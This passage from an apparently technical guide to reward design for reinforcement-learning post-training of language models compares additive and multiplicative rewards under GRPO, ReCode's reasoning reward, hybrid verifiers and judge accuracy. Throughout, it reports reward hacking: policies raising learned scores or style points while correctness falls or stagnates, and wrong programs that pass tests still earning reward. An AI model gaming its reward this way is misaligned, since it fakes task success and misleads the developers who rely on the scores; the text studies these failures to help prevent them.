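| Wrong and untidy | 0 | 0 |

Under addition, a tidy wrong answer earns as much as an untidy right one. Under multiplication, tidiness counts only among right answers.

Giving tidiness a smaller weight, such as 0.1, means a tidy wrong answer earns 0.1 while an untidy right one still earns 1, but under standard GRPO it doesn't weaken the push toward tidiness when every answer is wrong. Standard GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation. Suppose all eight answers to a hard problem are wrong and four are tidy. The average and the standard deviation are both 0.05, so the tidy answers get +1 and the untidy ones −1, as they would with a weight of 1. On that problem, the policy learns only to be tidy. Multiplying the correctness and tidiness scores gives all eight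 answers zero and leaves the policy unchanged. Versions of GRPO that skip the division would keep the effect of a small weight small.

The book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes a similar failure in an agent that searches for answers to questions. Its reward added points for good search behaviour to a score for correctness. By step 1,000, the training reward had reached about 0.50, while the share of exactly right answers had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. Making the behaviour points depend on correctness stopped the reward hacking. Verma warns that this approach fails when almost no answers are right, because the policy then has almost nothing to learn from. In that case, partial credit or training on worked examples has to come first.

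Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, applied the idea to the reasoning that a policy writes before its code. The reward is

`reward = format + pass + pass × reasoning`.

Here `format` is 1 if the answer has the required structure, `pass` is 1 if the program passes every test, and `reasoning` is a learned score from 0 to 1. A language model wrote the scorer's training data, which included a line of reasoning for each problem, an improved version and a version with a subtle flaw. The scorer learned to rank these versions using the Bradley–Terry loss.

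The table gives average accuracy on coding benchmarks for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct and on three mathematics benchmarks for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Training | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.4 | 24.5 |
| Correctness and format rewards | 54.9 | 48.0 |
| ReCode | 58.5 | 51.5 |

ReCode's gain over correctness and format rewards is about 3.5 points in both code and mathematics. The evidence is stronger for code, because most of the gain in mathematics comes from the 2024 AIME, where the scores of 33.3% and 26.7% differ by two problems. Longer answers don't explain the coding result, since the ReCode policy used 23.4% fewer tokens on average on LiveCodeBench.

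On 219 human-checked pairs of good and flawed reasoning, the reasoning scorer chose the better one 62.6% of the time, against 50% for guessing. When Fan and colleagues added its score to the reward, the score rose to nearly 1.0 within 50 steps while coding accuracy stagnated. Multiplying the score by the share of tests passed also worked less well than counting it only when a program passed every test. So a weak scorer can help if it only chooses among programs that pass, but a wrong program that passes the tests still earns the reasoning reward.

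A learned model can also correct a rule-based check that is too strict, by reviewing only the answers the rule rejects. Huang and colleagues recommend this hybrid in mathematics when rules reject too many right answers. Gupta and Joshi report that one hybrid raised accuracy by 2.3 points and training time by 25.7%. The model can still accept wrong answers among those it reviews. Huang and colleagues found that models that output a verdict directly were much harder to hack than models that write out their reasoning.

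### Where no check exists

Some tasks may have no usable check, such as a proof in ordinary language, a change to a project without tests, or a request for maintainable code. Developers must then rely on people or a learned score. Before using a score on such tasks, they should confirm that it works on similar tasks that do have a check. They would train the policy on the score alone and use the check to measure the policy's real accuracy.

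Zhu and colleagues ran a similar trial, expanding DeepCoder with 20,000 generated problems that had no tests. The policy trained on CodeScaler's scores improved from 38.6% to 39.6% on benchmarks with tests, while a policy trained on Skywork V2's scores collapsed.

The score must also keep working as the policy improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier without reference answers that rejected 68% of wrong answers from weaker models but only 17% from stronger ones. On the stronger models' answers, α is 83%, so J can't be above 0.17 even if the verifier accepts every right answer. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both kinds of error on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training.

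They also report a study in which training with judges of 81% accuracy or less made a policy worse than it was before training, while training with judges of 92% or more improved it. A score whose accuracy is below that range is a poor candidate for a training reward, but high accuracy isn't enough. Gadetsky and colleagues found that two scorers equally good at choosing solutions differed greatly as training rewards.

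To test the effect of style, the developers can take answers from late in the trial and make two edits to each. The first changes only the presentation, for instance by removing a claim that the work is correct, and the second introduces a real error. The error should lower the score far more than the change in presentation does. Ordinary answers are not enough, because Tiwari and colleagues found that rewording had little effect on them but a large effect on answers from a trained policy.

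The last resort is to have experts grade a sample of the highest-scoring answers on the intended task. A small sample can miss a rare flaw that raises the score, so the experts need to keep grading as training makes the flaw more common. They may not be able to grade often enough. In one controlled experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a trusted check had to be used on every second step to prevent collapse, and every tenth step wasn't enough. Few developers could pay experts to grade that often, so the score has to be hard to exploit before training begins.
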